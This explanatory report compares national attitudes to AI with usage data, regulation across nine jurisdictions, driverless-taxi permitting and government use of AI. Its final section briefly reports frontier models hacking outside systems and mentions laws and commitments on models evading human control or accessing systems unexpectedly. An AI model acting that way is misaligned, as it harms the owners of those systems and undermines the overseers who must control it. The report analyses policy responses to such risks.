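Enthusiasts can be more likely than other people to use AI within every country, even if countries with more enthusiasts have fewer users. Suppose that 80% of people in a poor country are excited about AI, and that 15% of the excited and 5% of the others use it. In total, 13% of the population uses AI. In a rich country, only 30% are excited, but 60% of them and 40% of the others use AI, so 46% of the population does. Concluding from the national figures that enthusiasm puts people off AI would be an ecological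 fallacy.

Use can also change attitudes. People who catch a chatbot inventing facts may become more nervous about AI but keep using it because it saves time. Heavy use could then reduce excitement, which would explain part of the correlation between countries.

The same error can arise at a smaller scale with Microsoft's American data. AI use averages 28.6% in counties with higher shares of 18- to 24-year-olds and 20.3% in other counties. Microsoft concludes that college students, who are among the most vocal about the risks of AI, are also helping to lead its adoption. That is plausible, and would mean that worry and use go together. But the data are about counties, and college towns also have lecturers, laboratories and fast internet connections, which could also raise use. To settle the question, researchers would have to ask the same people what they think of AI and how often they use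 it.

### How much people use AI, and how they use it

The Anthropic Economic Index, from the company that makes the Claude models, measures how much people use AI and for what. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country with 2% of the use and 1% of the people scores 2. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored about 4.6, South Korea 3.7, the United States 3.6, Indonesia 0.36 and India 0.27.

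By Anthropic's count of conversations, the average working-age American used Claude about 13 times as much as the average Indian. By Microsoft's count of users, the share of Americans who use AI is less than twice the share of Indians. The two measures differ partly because heavy users add far more conversations than occasional ones. Claude is also only one product, popular with programmers, and Anthropic does not offer it in China. But both measures put India far below the United States, even though Indians are very excited about AI and Americans much less so.

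Anthropic also sorts conversations with Claude into automation and augmentation. In automation, the user hands over a whole task. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, for example by asking for explanations or revising a draft together. People in countries with less Claude use per head hand over whole tasks more often.

This result remained when Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks in each country. The adjustment was needed because coding made up more than half of Indian use, compared with about a third worldwide, and programmers often ask for finished code, which could have produced the result.

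One possible reason Indian users hand whole tasks to Claude more often than Americans do is that they are more willing to rely on a machine. Another is that the first users in any country are unusual, often professionals who already know exactly what they want from the software. If the practice is a habit of early users, it should become less common in India as use spreads. If it reflects a lasting national attitude, it should remain more common there than in the United States even when Indians use Claude as much as Americans do.

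### Official surveys of people and firms

Official statisticians ask people directly whether they use AI, and they draw samples meant to represent the whole population. Commercial polls often lack such samples. For example, Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), a survey for Google, recruited people online in 20 of its 21 countries.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. Denmark had the highest share, at about 48%, and Italy one of the lowest, at about 20%. Microsoft's estimates for the first half of that year were almost the same for both countries, at 26.6% for Denmark and 25.8% for Italy. Microsoft's estimate for France was 14 points higher than for Denmark, while Eurostat's figure for France was lower than Denmark's.

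People may misremember or exaggerate their own use, but that is unlikely to create a 28-point gap between Danes and Italians. The disagreement is more likely to arise because Microsoft mixes in the worldwide figure where few users share data, which pulls countries towards the same value. Rankings among European countries are therefore much less certain than Microsoft's decimal places suggest, and France's high position is weaker evidence about attitudes than it first appears.

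Surveys of firms measure something different again, because employers may adopt AI even where most people never use it at home, or the reverse. In 2025, about 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, ranging from about 42% in Denmark to 5% in Romania. The US Census Bureau, which also surveys smaller firms, put the American figure at about 18% around the end of that year. Its estimate had been about 10% shortly before, until it broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. The change in wording raised the estimate by more than the share of people using AI grew in most countries in a year.

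## Where AI is deployed with the least oversight

Figures on AI use don't reveal how closely anyone supervises it. A country with few users may let companies do as they like, and one with many may have strict rules. Oversight is also easy to misjudge, because a government can pass a demanding law and then postpone it, or pass none and rely on an existing inspector with real power. An outsider can check four parts of it separately:

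- Binding rules: whether a law imposes duties on people who build or use AI, beyond the general law on fraud, safety or privacy.
- Dates and penalties: whether those duties apply today, and what it costs to break them.
- A regulator: whether an agency has the staff and the legal power to investigate.
- Human checking: whether the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must have a person review what it does.

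The rules for software that ranks job applicants differ between countries in their detail, fines and start dates. In South Korea, firms that sell it have had legal duties since January 2026, but the government is not yet fining those that ignore them. In France, the law is more detailed and the fines are far larger, but the relevant duties start only in December 2027. Japan's AI law contains no fines.

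### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies in all 27 member states, sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's official guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The next tier down covers high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Suppliers of these systems will have to document them, manage their risks and design them so that a person can supervise and stop them. Deployers will have to assign someone competent to supervise them.

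In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The duties for AI inside products that already need safety approval moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the law, which spares smaller firms a lot of legal work. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

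Worry about competitiveness explains the delay better than public attitudes do. European lawmakers relaxed the timetable even though excitement about AI fell in Germany and France, two of the EU's largest countries, between the 2025 and 2026 Ipsos surveys. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment delayed the deadline without fixing this. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems, which a bank would hardly notice but a start-up with one product might.

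Other parts of the Act already apply despite the delay. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have applied since August 2025. According to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, a Korean report (이 and 남, 2026), the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, when transparency duties also began. The largest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

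Enforcement depends on staffing. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in 2025. National authorities handle most other cases, and difficulty setting them up was another reason for the delay.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and suppliers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as medicine, hiring and lending, must manage its risks and arrange human supervision. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €18,000. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, so even the fixed sum is more than 800 times as large.

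The government also promised not to impose these fines for at least a year. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as a model for other countries. AWS sells AI services, so its praise suggests that companies don't find the law burdensome. The grace period ends in January 2027. 김 (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, reports that the country's main employers' federation asked for an extension in December 2026 because the government had not settled the detailed criteria, and that small firms and start-ups also said they were not ready.

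In August 2026 the Korean government added national ethics principles, covering values such as human dignity and the common good. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) cites experts who see the principles as more a declaration of values than a set of enforceable rules.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, set up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI research and use, and it expects companies to cooperate with the government. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, give advice and publish what they find, but they cannot fine anyone under the Act. The threat of bad publicity may work better in Japan than elsewhere because large firms there depend on good relations with ministries, but a foreign company with few Japanese customers has less to lose.

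### China

China has no single AI law, but its rules on chatbots are among the strictest anywhere. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, a category that includes nearly every chatbot. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

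These rules mainly govern what a system tells the public. The 2023 measures require output to reflect "core socialist values", and a chatbot that criticises the Communist Party is a bigger legal problem for its maker than one that gives poor advice on a loan. China's personal data law offers some protection in the second case, because people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them and can refuse one that a machine made alone. China therefore has binding rules, penalties, a powerful regulator and some human checking, but no independent court or newspaper can easily test whether the state applies the rules to itself.

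### Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, India and Britain

Singapore publishes detailed frameworks for companies that want to use AI responsibly and a software toolkit for testing systems against them, all of which are voluntary. Binding rules come from laws on particular subjects, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, and from strong regulators in finance, health and transport. The Monetary Authority of Singapore can therefore take serious action against a Singaporean bank that misuses AI, even without an AI law.

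The United Arab Emirates issued a charter of AI principles in 2024 that also carries no penalties. The country's best-known AI official, its minister for AI, is responsible for spreading the technology rather than inspecting it.

India considered an AI law but decided against one for now. The AI Governance Guidelines that its IT ministry published in November 2025 rely on existing laws, voluntary commitments and a new coordinating group. The exception is synthetic media, where binding rules have required online platforms since February 2026 to label AI-generated content and take down illegal material quickly.

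Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, which apply general principles the government set out in 2023. Its AI Security Institute has strong technical staff and tests the most advanced models, but it relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. A 2025 data law allowed organisations to make more decisions entirely by computer, provided people can contest them and have a human reconsider.

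### The United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). President Trump's main response to a series of safety failures in 2026 was an agreement with the companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, and "super intelligence" is just the president's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

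The one-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding". The text also mentions possible future laws or regulations (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only a start.

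The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post. Each signatory is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date. The White House task force that follows up the accord adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). But the deadlines are not legally binding, so a company that misses one risks embarrassment and perhaps a less friendly White House.

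Binding American rules on AI come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a pro-market think tank, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies with the most powerful models to be open about them, publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. California's law has applied since January 2026 and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. None of these laws requires a licence, so a company that publishes a weak safety plan and follows it is probably complying.

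The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. Trump warned them against it in December 2025, but six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that more and more states were doing it. Colorado's broader law against discrimination by AI systems has ended up in court. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

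The table compares the nine jurisdictions on the four parts of oversight.

| Jurisdiction | Binding rules specific to AI | Penalties in force in December 2026 | Main enforcers | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Yes, but not for high-risk duties | AI Office; national authorities | Required for high-risk uses from December 2027; privacy law already limits fully automated decisions |
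| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Suspended until January 2027 | Science ministry | Required for high-impact AI |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act, mostly general duties | None under the Act | Government headquarters without power to fine | Voluntary |
| China | Rules for chatbots, algorithms and labels | Yes | Cyberspace Administration | Right to refuse important fully automated decisions |
| Singapore | A few narrow laws | Under those and general laws | Sector regulators | Mostly voluntary |
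| United Arab Emirates | Few | Mostly under general laws | Sector and emirate regulators | Mostly voluntary |
| India | Labelling rules | Under those and general laws | IT ministry; sector regulators | Mostly voluntary |
| Britain | None general | Under general laws | Existing regulators | Right to have a person reconsider important decisions |
| United States | State laws | Under state laws | State attorneys general and agencies | Varies by state and use |

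In the table, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and India are among the countries with lighter oversight of ordinary commercial AI use. But the order depends on which aspect of oversight is compared. Singapore's written AI rules are lighter than South Korea's, but firms have more reason to fear Singapore's regulator, at least in banking.

### Do nervous publics get stricter rules?

Among these countries, those where more people are nervous about AI tend to have looser AI laws, the opposite of what would happen if public worry produced regulation. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, an average of 62% of people were nervous about AI in Singapore, Britain, India and the United States, none of which has a general national AI law. The average was 40% in Germany, France, South Korea and Japan, which do have one. China's figure was also 40%, and its chatbot rules are tighter than those of any of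 the others.

One possible reason is that rules calm people down, as aircraft inspections probably did. The timing makes this unlikely in Japan, where few people were nervous even before parliament passed the AI Promotion Act. Chance is a more likely explanation. Germany and France share one law, so they count as one case, and Japan counts as a country with an AI law only if a law without fines qualifies. Moving Japan to the other group would cut the gap between the averages from 21 points to about 12, but the gap would still be in the opposite direction from the prediction.

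The United States is the hard case because its public is nervous about AI and also leans toward more regulation. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% thought it would go too far. In all 50 states, more people worried about too little regulation than about too much.

Majorities in every state favour regulation, so opinion alone cannot explain why AEI could list only three states with laws on frontier models. Democrats control the government in all three. They are also large states, and most of the leading AI companies are in California, so party, size and the presence of the industry all distinguish these states from the rest better than attitudes do. The size of the majorities does vary, however, and comparing them might show that opinion has some effect.

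National AI regulation in the United States faces the obstacles that David Vogel found in other fields, above all party conflict. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so politicians of both parties were willing to protect regulation in general, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on any particular rule.

### Do trusting publics get lighter rules?

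People who trust their government might accept vague or voluntary rules because they expect officials to step in if something goes wrong. India fits this pattern, and Singapore fits it well, with voluntary AI frameworks and the highest trust in the Ipsos survey.

The United States has the lowest trust of the countries compared and no comprehensive federal AI law. Trust in Japan is almost as low, and its AI law has no fines. South Korea, Germany and France, which have the strictest general laws, rank in the middle on trust. Among the eight countries with figures, average trust is 54% in the four without a general AI law and 42% in the four with one. This fits the prediction, but the gap comes mostly from Singapore. Without it, the first average falls to 45% and the gap to three points.

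China doesn't seem to fit the pattern, though there is no reliable figure for trust in its government. Chinese respondents are the most excited about AI of any in these countries, but their country's rules are not light. The registration system exists because the party worries about what people might read and write, much as it did with the internet. It therefore reflects the state's distrust of the public, which surveys of the public's trust in the state don't measure.

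The distrust model of Aghion and colleagues predicts the same outcome, and it is consistent with Americans wanting regulation from a government they do not trust. But it wrongly assumes that voters get the regulation they ask for.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi can kill someone, whereas a chatbot mostly produces words that a user can ignore. Driverless taxis also need official permission, so national attitudes ought to have a good chance of affecting their deployment, which people can measure by counting cars and permits.

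In the United States, states decide whether driverless cars may operate. In California, companies need permission from the motor vehicle department to run the cars and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. In August 2023 the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and its rival Cruise sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines, but the city had no veto like the one British town councils held over electricity companies in the 1880s.

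The state could still withdraw its permission. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the crash, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later abandoned the business. Texas, by contrast, required no state authorisation specifically for driverless cars until a law of 2025. The federal safety agency does not license the cars in advance, but it collects crash reports and can order recalls. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past stopped school buses. That was roughly the size of its fleet, which was then carrying paying passengers in five metropolitan areas.

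In China, cities issue permits for driverless taxis under national trial rules. In August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing gave the search company Baidu the first permits to charge for rides with no driver or other staff in the car. By late 2025 Baidu's service covered 22 cities, a few of them abroad. Around the end of that year, Baidu and two rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, each reported a fleet of about a thousand vehicles or slightly more.

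The United Arab Emirates' cabinet itself approved a national licence for WeRide in July 2023, and in late 2025 the company received a permit for commercial rides without a safety driver in Abu Dhabi. It then had more than 100 self-driving taxis in the Middle East, most of them in Abu Dhabi, though many still carried a safety driver. Dubai and Riyadh were running trials.

| Place | Fleet around the end of 2025 | Who gives permission | Remaining human checking |
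|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Waymo: about 3,000 | State agencies | Remote staff who advise the car, roughly one per 40 cars |
| China | Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide: about 1,000 each, including some abroad | City governments, under national trial rules | Remote operators; national guidance sets one per three cars |
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide: about 100 | Cabinet and the emirate's transport regulator | Remote staff, and safety drivers in some cars |

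The United States and China differ more in how people still oversee driverless taxis than in the fleets themselves. Waymo's remote staff answer questions when a car is unsure, for example about a closed road, but the car keeps driving itself. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty worldwide at any time. China's transport ministry said in 2023 that fully driverless taxis should have at least one remote operator for every three vehicles. The US government has not set a ratio. Chinese practice may be looser than the ministry's figure, since Pony.ai was aiming for one person per 30 cars by the end of 2025.

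Public attitudes toward AI are a poor predictor of how many driverless taxis a country has. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, about six in ten American drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Yet the United States had about nine driverless taxis per million people, compared with at most two or so in China, where people are much more excited about AI. Wages are a simpler explanation. A taxi driver in San Francisco costs several times as much as one in Wuhan, so removing the driver saves more, just as a factory robot pays for itself sooner in a high-wage country. Abu Dhabi has perhaps 20 driverless taxis per million people, but it is a small, rich emirate whose government wanted to adopt them early.

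Public fear did have some influence through accidents. Cruise lost its business in California because of a crash, while Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same law. Regulators seem to have reacted to how a company behaved, which a national average of fear doesn't measure.

### AI in government decisions

Governments also use AI on their own citizens, and the authority that should supervise the system is often the one that bought it. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in announcing such use. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that uses AI to help draft and revise laws, which officials expected to shorten the process by up to 70%. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. Abu Dhabi separately plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) between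 2025 and 2027 on a program that includes more than 200 AI tools and aims to automate all government processes.

Ministers still approve the laws that the software helps to draft, and the AI in the cabinet has no vote. But there is no check from outside the government. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, only advises, and the data protection law does not cover government bodies that handle personal data. A resident who thinks that software has treated her unfairly has to complain to the authority that runs it.

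The Netherlands had those outside checks, but they worked slowly. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. The authority chose the model itself and needed no outside approval. Applicants without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, so formally a human made every decision. But Amnesty International found in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored high.

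Human review can correct far more errors when officials can see why a system flagged someone. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2,000 families. Officials who can see the reasons might clear half of them, leaving 1,000 under suspicion. Officials who see only a high score may assume the family has something to hide, and if they clear one in ten, 1,800 remain under suspicion.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many repay their whole childcare benefit. Its risk model was only one cause, because the law itself was harsh and officials also targeted people by other means. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. Journalists, members of parliament and an independent regulator exposed the system, but only about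 eight years after it started. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which cover decisions on public benefits, would require a supervisor who understands the system. The original Act gave public bodies until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line.

The two cases show the opposite of what the survey figures might suggest. Trust in AI is far higher in the Emirates, but the figures don't measure what happens to a resident when a decision is wrong. The OECD argues that AI could raise trust in public institutions, depending on how governments deploy, regulate and explain it. If so, today's trust partly reflects how well earlier systems worked, and one scandal like the Dutch one could reduce it quickly.

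### Models inside the companies that build them

The strongest models need separate treatment because the companies that build them often use them first. A company trains a model, tests it, and often uses it for its own programming and research before releasing it. If a company finished a new model every four months and used each one internally for four months before selling it, its most capable model would always be one that nobody outside could buy. National surveys of users don't measure the use of such a model, because its users are a few thousand employees, most of them in the United States.

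Most AI rules also begin to apply when a model is released. The EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. China's 2023 measures cover services to the public but not companies that only develop or use generative AI internally. Lawmakers had reasons for these exemptions, since regulating every experiment would burden universities and small firms. But stricter conditions for release could encourage a company to keep a powerful model in house for longer, where fewer rules apply.

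Laws in the EU and California are partial exceptions. The EU requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 training calculations, a level at which the law presumes serious risks, so officials may learn of a model before Europeans can use it. California's law goes further. It requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades human control, and to send regular summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency office. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for such companies. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, roughly 1.4 million times the fine.

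The White House Accord applies more directly to this problem, but it has the weakest enforcement. Among other commitments, the companies agreed in December to monitor their models so that they do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The commitment responds to recent events. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The owners of those systems had no say in how OpenAI supervised its models, and their own countries' AI laws would not have required an inspection beforehand.

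The companies' own rules therefore provide most of the oversight. Managers decide what an unreleased model may connect to, who reads the records of what it did, and when to stop it. Anthropic finds that Claude users in some countries hand over whole tasks more often than users in others. Inside the companies, a handful of executives decide whether to hand over whole tasks, and the decision concerns staff, security and competition. These executives' attitudes to risk matter a great deal, but a sample of 750 Americans is no guide to them.

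Other countries have little influence over AI models that American companies have not released. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU can fine an American company over a model it sells to Europeans, but it has much less power over one the company has not released.
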